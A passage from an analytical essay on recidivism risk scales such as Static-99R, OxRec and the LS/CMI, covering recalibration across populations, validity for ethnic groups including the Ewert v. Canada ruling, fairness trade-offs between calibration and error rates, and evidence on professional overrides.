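A simple shift would work only if the last column were constant, but it falls steadily to 1. Lee and Hanson conclude that preselection makes relatively little difference to the estimate for scores of 6 and above. That is a fair description by a score of 8, but it seems to understate the difference at a score of 6, where one estimate (25.7%) is nearly 1.5 times the other (17.6%) and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

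This is probably because risk factors tend to occur together. A man with a long record of sexual and violent offences usually has many current problems as well, so learning that the authorities consider him high-risk adds little. It adds a lot for a man with a score of 2, because most men with that score do not have such problems.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that some problem the scale doesn't measure triples a man's odds of reoffending, whatever his score. The problem affects 10% of men with a score of 2 and 80% of men with a score of 8, and the average reoffending rates for those scores match the routine table's 4.6% and 31%. If an agency selects only men with the problem, the rate rises to about 10.9% for a score of 2 and about 35% for a score of 8. These rates are close to the real high-risk norms, even though the problem multiplies the odds by the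 same amount at both scores. Officials may also select a man with a bad record because of the record alone, which the score already counts, and this may add to the difference between the two increases.

Preselection therefore changes the slope as well as the constant. In the 2016 norms, each point multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.44 in routine samples and about 1.28 in high-risk ones. An evaluator could correct for both changes, but would need outcomes for high scorers as well as low scorers. The high-risk slope is also uncertain, because it comes from five samples with a total of 164 reoffenders. The high-risk norm group shrank when the developers excluded a large sample called Bridgewater (Elwood, Kelley and Mund, 2017, *The 2015 static-99r*).

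### OxRec outside Sweden

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, or OxRec, is a well-documented example of recalibration because its developers published the full formula and set out in advance how they would adapt it. They built the tool on data from Swedish prisoners to estimate the chance of violent reoffending from 14 features, including age, sex, previous violence, employment and drug use. To adapt it to a new population, researchers first apply the formula unchanged. If the predicted rates are wrong, they update the baseline risk, which affects everyone. If that isn't enough, they multiply all the feature weights by the same number. As a last resort, they estimate new weights for individual features, which amounts to building a different tool.

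In the Netherlands, researchers tested the tool on 9,072 people released from prison. Within two years, 16% had a new conviction for violence, compared with 21% in Sweden, and the unchanged formula predicted far too many reoffenders. The size of the error closely matched the difference in reoffending rates between the two countries, which suggests that much of the error came from the changed base rate. After the first two corrections, the predicted and observed totals agreed.

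Recalibration did not restore the accuracy of the ranking. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.76 in a separate Swedish validation sample. Part of the loss may come from cruder data. For example, the Dutch records had no diagnosis of alcohol use disorder, so the researchers used an item about "drinking a lot" instead. A different mix of prisoners could also have lowered the AUC, and the published figures are not enough to tell the two effects apart.

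In England, the score underestimated reoffending instead. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, followed 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area. The AUC was 0.71, but 43% reoffended violently within two years, about 1.7 times as many as the formula predicted. Most of this gap probably comes from how the studies counted reoffending rather than from differences between the prisoners, since official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar. The Swedish study counted only convictions, while the English one also counted people whom the police suspected of a violent offence. Even with perfect calibration, a score of 43% would therefore mean a 43% chance of conviction in Sweden, but a 43% chance of either conviction or police suspicion in England.

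Besides changing the baseline, the English correction multiplied the combined weight of the features by 0.54 for two-year risk, so a difference between two prisoners counts for about half as much as in the Swedish formula. Beaudry and colleagues describe the effects of the features as similar in the two countries and kept their relative weights. The 0.54 suggests that the effects were similar in proportion but much weaker in England, perhaps because police warnings were used in place of clinical diagnoses and because suspicion is a noisier outcome than conviction.

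After recalibration, the English totals matched too, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers checked the new formula on the same people they had used to adjust it. Even for them, the formula slightly overstated risk for the lowest scorers and understated it for the highest. A stronger test would apply the recalibrated formula to people released in a later year.

All these corrections require data on people who have already reoffended. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* (Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021) cites a recommendation of at least 1,000 cases and 100 reoffenders for stable local estimates. Where 4% of men reoffend within five years, finding 100 reoffenders means following 2,500 men for five years. AI developers have no such follow-up data on misuse, so they cannot make even the first correction.

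### Static-99R and the VRAG-R in the field

Baudin and colleagues tested Static-99R on Swedish men whom courts had sent for psychiatric investigation after a sexual offence in the 1990s. Among the 100 men with five years of follow-up, the AUC was 0.79, and each additional point on the scale multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.45, the same as in the pooled international data. Eleven men reoffended, fewer than the 15.75 predicted by the routine norms or the 20.18 predicted by the high-risk norms.

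This result is surprising because the developers had assembled the high-risk norms partly with mentally disordered offenders in mind. An evaluator who reasonably chose that table would have predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. The errors were most obvious among the 41 men with scores of 3 or less, none of whom reoffended, though the high-risk table predicted about four. The study had only 11 reoffenders, too few to estimate the size of the error precisely, and the routine norms might be slightly too low for such men. The evidence against the high-risk table is stronger, because chance would not easily produce such a large overprediction.

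Researchers scored those Swedish men from files and checked whether their scores agreed. In ordinary use, busy staff with varied training do the scoring. Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *Field Validity of Static-99 R and STABLE-2007 with 4,433 Men Serving Sentences*, examined scores that probation officers in British Columbia had assigned as part of their work. Static-99R still ranked the men with moderate accuracy, close to its average in other field studies, but the men reoffended less often than the norms predicted.

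American studies have found larger errors. According to Helmus, the observed five-year rates were about half of what the routine norms predicted, both for 1,626 men in California and for 17,455 men released from prison in Texas. In a Minnesota study of roughly 500 men, the observed four-year rate was less than half the predicted rate. Incomplete records may explain some of the gap, because if a man returns to prison for a new sexual offence and his file lists only "parole revocation", researchers will count him as not having reoffended. The 2021 update, which added American data, lowered the routine rates, but only from 5.6% to 4.6% for a score of 2.

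In some populations, the score also ranks people less accurately. Among men whom Texas had screened for civil commitment, the original Static-99 had an AUC of only 0.57. Those men had probably all looked dangerous to begin with, so this may partly be the problem of the second invented prison, where the men were too alike. Poor scoring may also have contributed. When the British Columbia researchers pooled 15 field studies of Static-99R, accuracy was higher where the agency had a proper training system for its staff than where the quality of training was unknown. Scores from a badly trained officer have a weaker link to reoffending than those in the norm group, and adjusting the table cannot restore the lost ranking.

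Rates are the part of a score that usually fails in a new population, but researchers have been much slower to check them than rankings. By 2026 there were 15 validation studies of the VRAG-R, covering 3,932 people in seven countries. Their pooled AUC is 0.72 for violent reoffending, with no sign of variation between studies beyond chance, and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. For offending of any kind the pooled figure is 0.71, but individual studies ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. Only two of the 15 reported even a basic statistical test of calibration, so nobody can say how well the scale's published rates match actual reoffending across these countries.

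### Decisions that need a probability

A score that ranks sexual offenders correctly within each of two populations can still rank the combined list badly. In the current tables, a man with a score of 4 from a preselected high-risk group has an expected five-year rate of 17.3%, and a man with a score of 6 from a routine group has a rate of 17.6%. A national treatment programme that ranked them by score would put the second man well ahead, although their risks are practically equal. Helmus argues that ranking is enough for almost all decisions about sexual offenders, because agencies mostly have to decide who gets treatment or closer supervision first, but this is right only when an agency has a single population.

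Some laws also set an absolute threshold. As of 2015, 20 American states and the District of Columbia allowed civil commitment of sexual offenders, and most of their statutes refer in some form to the offender's likelihood of reoffending. Courts in Washington state require that he be "more likely than not" to reoffend, meaning a probability above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that one of the most severe restrictions on liberty depends on the least reliable figure a risk scale provides.

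A man with a score of 7 is at about the 97th percentile in either table. A court may want to know his risk over the rest of his life, for which the developers use a 20-year projection. The workbook by Helmus and colleagues gives 40.2% in the routine table and 51.1% in the high-risk one, so he is below the threshold in the first and above it in the second. The choice of table depends on how many risk factors he has outside the scale, which evaluators usually judge with a second instrument. In a place like Texas, where observed rates were half of the expected ones, both figures may be far too high.

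The outcome in the table also differs from the one in the statute. Washington's law concerns "predatory acts of sexual violence", while Static-99R's rates include offences such as exhibitionism. In a representative Austrian sample, counting only offences with physical contact reduced the five-year rate from 6% to 4%. However, some offences go undetected, so true rates are higher than recorded rates by an unknown amount. In one set of models that Helmus discusses, a recorded rate of 15% could correspond to a true rate of 19% to 82%, depending on the assumptions, though Helmus considers the upper end unlikely.

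Helmus still accepts that evaluators must sometimes give a court a number, and asks them to warn that it may not hold across samples and settings. A judge cannot learn from a general warning whether the uncertainty matters in a particular case. It does matter for the man with a score of 7, and an evaluator could show this by reporting both figures, explaining what would justify using each table, and pointing out that the figures fall on opposite sides of the legal line.

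## Scores used on groups missing from the norm sample

An evaluator who gives a court the figures from both Static-99R tables still assumes that one table describes men like the one being assessed, which is doubtful for some men. The developers built the original Static-99 on 1,228 men from Canadian and British institutions, and Sreenivasan, Garrick and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting the Likelihood of Future Sexual Recidivism*, note that the samples were mostly white. According to Palo Alto University's *Static-99 and Static-99R May NOT Work for Latino Offenders*, the studies behind the scale's items included no Latino men, and the 2003 and 2009 norms included few. Agencies still apply such scales to men from groups with little or no representation in the samples, and a Canadian prisoner spent almost two decades challenging this practice.

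### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's three Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began complaining that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned five of them:

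- the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which measures psychopathy but which assessors also use to judge risk
- the VRAG
- the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, another actuarial scale for violent reoffending
- the original Static-99
- the sex offender version of the Violence Risk Scale, which assessors use alongside treatment

Prison staff had considered results from some of these tools when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

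At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to work somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference would be tolerable or severe. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the judge found her evidence of little help. The judge also found that the prison service had known of the concern since 2000 and had done no research on these five tools. The service had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners as a result.

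The lower courts disagreed about who had to prove what. The Federal Court of Appeal said Ewert had to show that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court rejected that test. The law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to make its information about offenders accurate, and seven of the nine judges held that it had breached this duty by ignoring a credible doubt for so long. To keep using the tools, it would at least have to research whether and how far their accuracy differed for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them. The other two judges thought the law required the service only to record test scores correctly.

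The ruling is narrow. The judges did not find that the tools overstate Indigenous prisoners' risk, and said the evidence could not have supported such a finding. They noted that an inaccurate tool might also understate risk and so endanger the public. They rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, banned none of the tools and left every past decision about him in place. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), a summary for the public, says that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. That goes further than the judgment, which required research and made the next step depend on the results.

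In 2012 Babchishin and colleagues had already compared 319 Indigenous men with 1,269 other men and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.74 for Static-99 and its revision, but they had not examined calibration. Lee, Hanson and Blais (2018) explain in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* that the Supreme Court could consider only research that the trial judge had found credible. Public Safety Canada, the government department responsible for the prison service, published their study in response to the ruling. The study covers only one of the five tools, in its revised form. They also cite a study which found that a second tool, the Violence Risk Scale, predicted sexual reoffending for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous men.

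### Ranking across ethnic groups

Lee and colleagues combined five Canadian samples of men the authorities had already treated as high-risk or high-need. The table gives their five-year results for Static-99R. The rates for a score of 6 come from the curves they fitted.

| | Indigenous men | White men | High-risk norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men followed | 599 | 1,375 | |
| Reoffended | 97 (16.2%) | 164 (11.9%) | |
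| AUC | 0.61 | 0.70 | |
| Rise in odds per point | 21% | 36% | 28% |
| Rate for a score of 2 | 10.2% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Rate for a score of 6 | 19.5% | 17.2% | 25.7% |

Lee and colleagues call the difference in ranking small, but it seems larger than that at five years, when the AUC of 0.61 for Indigenous men was about halfway between guessing and the figure for white men. At ten years the AUCs were closer, at 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men. Some of the gap probably comes from the mix of cases, because the Indigenous men's scores were less spread out in all five samples. But each point also seemed to add less risk for Indigenous men, although that difference could be due to chance.

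Individual items may also work differently across groups. Younger white men reoffended more often than older ones, as the scale assumes, but age made almost no difference among Indigenous men. Indigenous men with a conviction for a non-contact offence, which adds a point to the score, reoffended slightly less often than those without one. These findings are fragile because only 12 of the Indigenous men had such a conviction and only two were 60 or older. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the three points that the scale subtracts at that age. How well an item predicts reoffending also varies among samples for reasons other than ethnicity. In *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R*, Helmus and Thornton (2015) examined 22 samples and found that about half the items predicted reoffending better in some samples than in others,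 most often depending on the country.

Evidence for one scale may not extend to a similar one. Static-2002R shares eight items with Static-99R, but its five-year AUC for Indigenous men was 0.56, not reliably better than guessing. Lee and colleagues could not explain the low AUC, and with only 35 reoffenders it may be due to chance. They still advise against using Static-2002R to estimate Indigenous men's risk of sexual reoffending, which is reasonable when a better-supported alternative exists.

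The broadest review, *Predictive accuracy of Static-99R across different racial/ethnic groups* (Ahmed, Lee and Helmus, 2023), combined 17 studies. Static-99R ranked men better than chance in every group. It was clearly less accurate for Indigenous men than for white or non-Indigenous men, and about equally accurate for Black and white men. It did well in two samples of Asian men. It was less accurate for Hispanic men when the analysis assumed the same true accuracy in every study, but the difference was not significant when the analysis allowed true accuracy to vary between studies.

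In a study of 1,911 men released from prison in Texas, Static-99R did rather poorly for both Latino and white men. Its AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.58 for Latino men and from 0.59 to 0.65 for white men. Some of the results for white men were statistically significant and none of those for Latino men were, but the difference between the groups was not itself significant, so the results don't show that the scale works for one group and fails for the other.

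### Calibration across ethnic groups

Lee and colleagues conclude that the high-risk table fits Indigenous men. They made the comparison at a score of 2, where the expected five-year reoffending rate was 11.3% and the estimated rate for Indigenous men was 10.2%. The estimate for white men was only 5.7%, so the table fitted them worse even though they dominated its norm sample. But at a score of 6, the table overstates the risk of both groups. At ten years, the expected rate for a score of 2 was 19.2%, and the estimate for Indigenous men was about 12%. That gap is large enough to matter to a parole board. It narrowly missed statistical significance, but a study with 90 reoffenders could easily fail to detect a real error of that size. Ahmed and colleagues describe the results of the two calibration studies of Indigenous men as mixed.

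*Similar Predictive Accuracy of the Static-99R Risk Tool* (Lee and Hanson, 2017) reports on 789 white, 466 Black and 719 Hispanic men in California. The AUC was above 0.70 in each group. Among men with a score of 2, between 2.4% and 3.0% reoffended within five years, depending on the group, while the norms of the time predicted 5.6%. The norms therefore overestimated reoffending at that score by about a factor of two in all three groups. A study of a group missing from the norm sample needs a comparison group from the same system, because researchers who followed only the Hispanic men might well have blamed ethnicity for an error that came from the place, the period or the records.

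The way a sample is selected can produce errors as large as these. Sreenivasan and colleagues also studied men in California, but 31% of the 137 reoffended sexually within five years, and those with scores of 2 and 3 did so more often than the original norms predicted. The researchers drew the sample from files that were still active more than a decade after release, and these mostly belonged to men who had been in trouble again. They acknowledge that this probably inflated the rate.

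### Men who disappear from the records

Deportation can create the opposite error. An immigrant who is deported after his sentence will not appear in American arrest records again, even if he reoffends. If 1,000 immigrants finish their sentences, 400 are deported immediately, and 6% of the 600 who stay reoffend, the records will show 36 reoffenders. Researchers who mistakenly divide by all 1,000 will report a rate of 3.6%. They may then conclude that the norms overstate immigrants' risk, and an agency that lowered the rates in its table to match would understate the risk of those who stay. Researchers can avoid this mistake by ending each man's follow-up on the day he leaves the country.

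*Utility of the Static-99 and Static-99R With Latino Sex Offenders* (Leguízamo, Lee and colleagues, 2015) studied 483 Latino men, of whom only about nine (1.9%) reoffended. The scales predicted reoffending among men born in the United States or Puerto Rico, but not among immigrants from elsewhere. Deportation may have affected these results. The authorities certainly deport some such immigrants, and Ackerman and Furman (2013) studied a group of them in *An Analysis of Latino Male Immigrant Sex Offenders in Florida*.

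Other explanations are possible. Immigrants may really offend less, as research reported by PsyPost suggests is true in general. Victims in some communities may be less willing to go to the police. Evaluators may also lack records from a man's country of origin, which would make his score too low as well. The study had nine reoffenders split between two groups, which is too few to separate these explanations or to provide more than weak evidence that the scales fail for immigrants.

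### Equal calibration and equal error rates

Even with perfect records, a score that is equally well calibrated in two groups can produce more false alarms in one of them. This was the issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black ones to have been rated low risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating had the same positive predictive value for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were well calibrated for both.

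Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why by rearranging the formula for the positive predictive value. With P for the base rate, s for the sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and V for the positive predictive value,

f = P / (1 − P) × (1 − V) / V × s

If two groups have the same V and s, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so P / (1 − P) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal V and s, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

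Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% in A and 30% in B. The choice is between a score that is calibrated in both groups and one that has equal error rates across them.

| | Labelled high risk | Reoffend if labelled high | Reoffend if labelled low | False positive rate | Reoffenders missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First score, group A | 600 | 70% | 20% | 36% | 16% |
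| First score, group B | 200 | 70% | 20% | 9% | 53% |
| Second score, group A | 500 | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Second score, group B | 420 | 50% | 16% | 30% | 30% |

With the first score, a label means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be labelled high risk in group A as in group B. The second score removes that difference, but "high risk" now means a 70% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same label differently depending on their group.

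No cleverer score can escape the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores with any number of levels. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average among people who do not. Treat each score as an expected rate, and call the two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate P, so

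Px + (1 − P)y = P, which gives y = P(1 − x + y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but P is not, the equation can hold for both only if y is 0 and x is 1. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction. If prediction is not perfect, the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

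Which kind of equality matters more depends on what the label leads to. If it leads to a longer sentence, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended are more likely to be given one if they belong to one group than another. Chouldechova concentrates on this harm. If the label leads to a place in a useful programme, the people the score misses are harmed more. The base rates are also suspect, because they count recorded reoffending and the police may watch one group more closely.

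The theorem also limits what research after Ewert can achieve. In Lee and colleagues' samples, the base rate was 16.2% for Indigenous men and 11.9% for white men. With those rates, a score with equal predictive values and equal sensitivity for both groups would wrongly flag Indigenous men who did not reoffend at about 1.4 times the rate for white men who did not. The Supreme Court read the law as requiring the prison service to pursue equality in outcomes as well as accuracy, but even a thoroughly validated tool could produce unequal outcomes.

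### "Not validated on this group, therefore not usable"

Critics of a score often argue from the lack of research on a group to a ban on using the score for it. Written out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Researchers have not tested the score on this group.
2. The group may differ from the norm group in ways that affect the score's accuracy.
3. So nobody knows how accurate the score is for this group.
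4. An agency should not base serious decisions on information of unknown accuracy.
5. So the agency should not use the score for this group.

The second premise is too easy to satisfy. Everyone belongs to countless groups that no researcher has studied separately, such as left-handed men from small towns, so if a possible difference were enough, no score could be used for anyone. There has to be a reason to expect a difference, as there is for Indigenous Canadians because of their history and their treatment by police and courts. Even then, it is hard to define the group. In *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, Ewert uses the subtitle of a chapter about his case to object to an "assumption of homogeneity". The objection also applies to the research, since Lee and colleagues had to treat First Nations, Inuit and Métis men, drawn largely from the Prairies, as one group.

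The first conclusion, step 3, overstates how little is known about ranking. Static-99R has ranked men better than chance in most of the groups researchers have tested, so it would probably do so in the next one, though perhaps less well. The conclusion is more justified about expected rates. But Helmus and Thornton note that the rate for a score of 2 ranged from 3% in some samples to 20% in others, and those samples were mostly white. Someone who rejects the rates for an untested ethnic group should therefore be nearly as wary of them for a white man in an untested jurisdiction.

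The most serious objection is to the third premise, step 4. A prison has to give every prisoner some security level, and if staff don't use the score, they will usually use their own judgement. Nobody has validated that judgement on the group either, and in general it predicts reoffending less well than a score does. In Ewert, the government argued that actuarial tools protect prisoners from clinicians' biases. The trade-off that Kleinberg and colleagues proved also applies to human ratings. Applied consistently, step 4 would forbid both the score and the judgement, leaving the prison with no way to decide.

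This reply is a strong argument against banning a score without a better replacement, but it does not show that the score is the better choice for the group in question. The score's advantage over judgement comes from studies of other people, and an item that predicts in the opposite direction in the new group could eliminate that advantage. A score also repeats the same mistake for every member of a group and presents it as a number that looks scientific. Some decisions need no prediction. For example, a legislature can fix a release date, or a prison can start everyone at a low security level and respond to behaviour. The government argued that the tools are valuable because researchers can check them scientifically, and the Supreme Court reasoned that this gives the prison service more reason to do the checking.

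Lee and colleagues argue that how much checking a score needs depends on the decision. In their example, the same score means a 30% risk for white men and a 20% risk for Indigenous men. A parole board that releases only people with a risk below 5% would refuse both, but one with a limit of 25% would release only the Indigenous men. An agency should therefore have to show that the score ranks members of the group usefully, that any error in the rates is too small to move them across the decision threshold, and that the alternative to the score is no better. The existing evidence on Static-99R and Indigenous men is probably sufficient for a treatment waiting list, where only the order matters, but it is too limited for a decision that depends on a precise probability.

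Some groups are too small for a proper validation study. At the five-year reoffending rate among the Indigenous men in these samples, a study would need more than 600 men already selected as high in risk or need to include the recommended 100 reoffenders. There may never be that many Inuit men to follow. Forbidding the score until such a study exists would permanently leave them to unaided judgement, so an agency has to rely on results from the most similar group that researchers have studied and not use the score for decisions that depend on an exact rate.

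## Expert override of a score

Many agencies allow an expert override, in which a professional starts from the score and then replaces the risk level it gives with another. This offers a middle course between trusting the score and ignoring it when a prisoner's group is missing from the norm sample. Canadian provinces, for example, have used the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a successor to the LSI-R. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2021) explains that an officer rates 43 items and adds up the ratings, and the total corresponds to one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". A later section of the form lets the officer move the person to another level.

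Structured professional judgement produces no score for an expert to override. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, an overview of the field, explains that evaluators rate each factor 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present. They have no set rule for combining the ratings, and the designers of one such tool thought that a single factor could justify calling someone high-risk. When an expert overrides a score, researchers have two risk levels for the same person, the formula's and the expert's, and can check which fitted the outcome better.

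### The broken-leg case

The classic argument for overrides comes from Meehl, who generally favoured formulas. In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, he imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible would abandon that estimate on learning that the professor had just broken his leg.

The argument works because a broken leg is rare, decisive and easy to recognise. If broken legs were common, the people who built the formula would have had enough cases to give them a weight, and it would not need correcting. The fact must also outweigh all the formula's inputs, since one that lowered the chance from 90% to 80% would seldom change a decision. And a doctor can see a broken leg on an X-ray, but a probation officer who senses that a man is "about to blow" may be wrong about both the man and what the feeling predicts.

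Reliable recognition is the hardest of these conditions to meet because the decisive fact is rare. Suppose a score rates 1,000 men as high-risk and 40% of them would reoffend. Ten of the men are so ill that their real risk is 2%. The officers spot all ten, but they also mistakenly see a decisive reason for leniency in 99 of the other 990. They lower the risk level of 109 men, and only ten of those changes are right. The 109 men reoffend at a rate of about 37%, only slightly below the 40% for the whole group. Because only 1% of the men have a real "broken leg", most of those the officers identify are false positives.

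Some clinicians object more generally that a rate calculated from a group gives no information about an individual. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) lists this among the standard criticisms of actuarial tools. But overrides also depend on knowledge about groups. The doctor expects the professor to stay at home because other people with broken legs do.

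### Formulas against unaided judgement

Formulas usually predict more accurately than experts working without a score. The best-known comparison is a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies from many fields. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and far more accurate in about a third of the comparisons, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. In a 2006 review of 67 studies, formulas were 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate at predicting violent or criminal behaviour.

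The evidence on reoffending was long weaker than these figures suggest. In 2021 Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing systematic reviews and found that none had directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgements. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many had used a legal or administrative decision in place of an expert's judgement of risk, though a court may detain someone for reasons other than risk. A 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues pooled 31 studies that made the direct comparison, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgements did, and the result held after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias.

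Actuarial scales predict sexual reoffending moderately better than unaided judgement does. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, combined results from 79 samples. Under the usual assumption that scores are normally distributed, their averages for sexual reoffending convert to AUCs of about 0.69 for actuarial scales built to predict it and 0.62 for unaided judgement.

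In structured professional judgement, evaluators rate a fixed list of items and then give an overall verdict. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon compared these verdicts with the sum of the item ratings in five studies. The verdict did better in three studies and the sum in two, mostly by small margins. In both studies that favoured the sum, the verdicts came from students with little experience. A later survey of 113 studies, which Palo Alto University also describes, found structured judgement about as accurate as actuarial scales. Much of a formula's advantage over unaided judgement may therefore come from considering the right facts every time, and less from the arithmetic.

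These studies don't settle whether overrides help. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon point out that almost all the experts in them had no access to an actuarial score. An officer considering an override already has the score and could match its accuracy by leaving it unchanged.

### Accuracy before and after an override

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), in the journal Psychology, Public Policy, and Law, gathered 21 studies of eight tools used with adult and young offenders. Some of the studies separately analysed people whose risk levels had been overridden. For them, the overrides removed almost half of the score's advantage over guessing, lowering the AUC from 0.674 (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) for the original levels to 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646) for the levels that the assessors substituted.

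Restricting the analysis to overridden people makes the loss of predictive accuracy easier to see. If officers override 10% of cases, about 81% of all pairs of people include no one whose level changed, so the AUC for the whole caseload would fall only slightly even if officers chose the new levels at random.

But the restricted figure can also make a good override look bad, because it compares overridden people only with one another. Suppose officers move 200 people to the high level, 100 whom the score rates low and 100 whom it rates moderate, and 35 of the first group and 45 of the second reoffend. Their combined rate is 40%, the same as for people whom the score itself rates high, so the officers were right to move them. Yet the AUC within the 200 drops from 0.55 to 0.50, because they now all have the same rating. A fairer test also compares overridden people with everyone else.

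*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison for 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers score 15 items on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which places each person at one of four risk levels. They overrode the result for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of the changes were upward. Among the people whose level was overridden, the AUC for rearrest within two years fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The study then matched these people with others who had no override but were similar in score, age, sex, race and district. In the table, the rates for the matched people are calculated from the study's regression equation, and the others are direct counts.

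| Level | Rearrested: matched people without an override | Rearrested: overridden people, by the level from their score | Rearrested: overridden people, by the level officers chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | about 6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | about 18% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | about 29% | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | about 39% | 18.2% (33 people) | 16.9% |

Apart from the 33 people who had scored high, the overridden people were rearrested at almost exactly the rates expected for their original risk levels. The officers had picked people who were no more likely to be rearrested than others with the same score. This is stronger evidence against the overrides than the fall in the AUC.

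Closer supervision might have prevented some offences among the people whom officers moved up. Cohen and colleagues dismiss this possibility because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels, but the two rates would match whatever the effect of supervision, since both sets contain the same 27,480 people. Supervision still seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because it would have had to cut rearrests among those moved to the high level from about 39% to 17%, and the results would have had to match the original scores' predictions closely by coincidence. A smaller effect is possible.

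### Sexual offenders and upward overrides

Nearly half of the federal overrides followed a policy that let officers raise the risk level of anyone with a conviction for a sexual offence. Officers moved 93% of this group to the highest level, so the AUC was almost certain to be near 0.5, and it was 0.51. When officers overrode at their own discretion, they usually moved people by one level, and the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

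The defence of the policy was that a general crime-prediction tool might miss the risk of a sexual crime. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, tested that idea with the LS/CMI in Canada. Among sexual offenders, the score had an AUC of 0.77 for any reoffending and 0.74 for sexual reoffending, even though only 3.7% committed another recorded sexual offence. So the general tool ranked them quite well on the outcome that worried officers most. According to Cohen and colleagues, assessors in that study overrode the scores of 35% of the 1,905 sexual offenders and 15% of the 24,245 other people. They raised risk levels far more often than they lowered them, and the changes reduced accuracy for every type of reoffending. Accuracy fell most for the sexual offenders, whose levels the assessors had raised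 too far.

In Ontario, Orton and colleagues found a similar pattern among 40,539 people assessed with the province's own version of the tool. Staff overrode 15.4% of the results, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted ones. The override rate also varied with a person's sex, race and offence.

In Minnesota, a committee that includes the prison warden, a police officer and a treatment professional sets a released man's risk level, which determines how widely the authorities notify the community about him. The committee starts from the MnSOST-3, a score built on sexual offenders from the state's own prisons. Duwe and Rocque (2018) studied 650 men released in 2012, and Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises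 the results. The committees overrode the score in about half of the cases. In the 441 cases usable for the comparison, the committees' levels predicted reoffending significantly worse than the score's. Only 26 of the 650 men were rearrested for a sexual offence within four years, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The committees could consider facts that seem decisive enough to justify overriding a score, such as a crippling illness or a man's stated intention to reoffend. But such facts are too rare to appear in the files of half of all released men. A high override rate therefore suggests that the experts are reweighing ordinary information.

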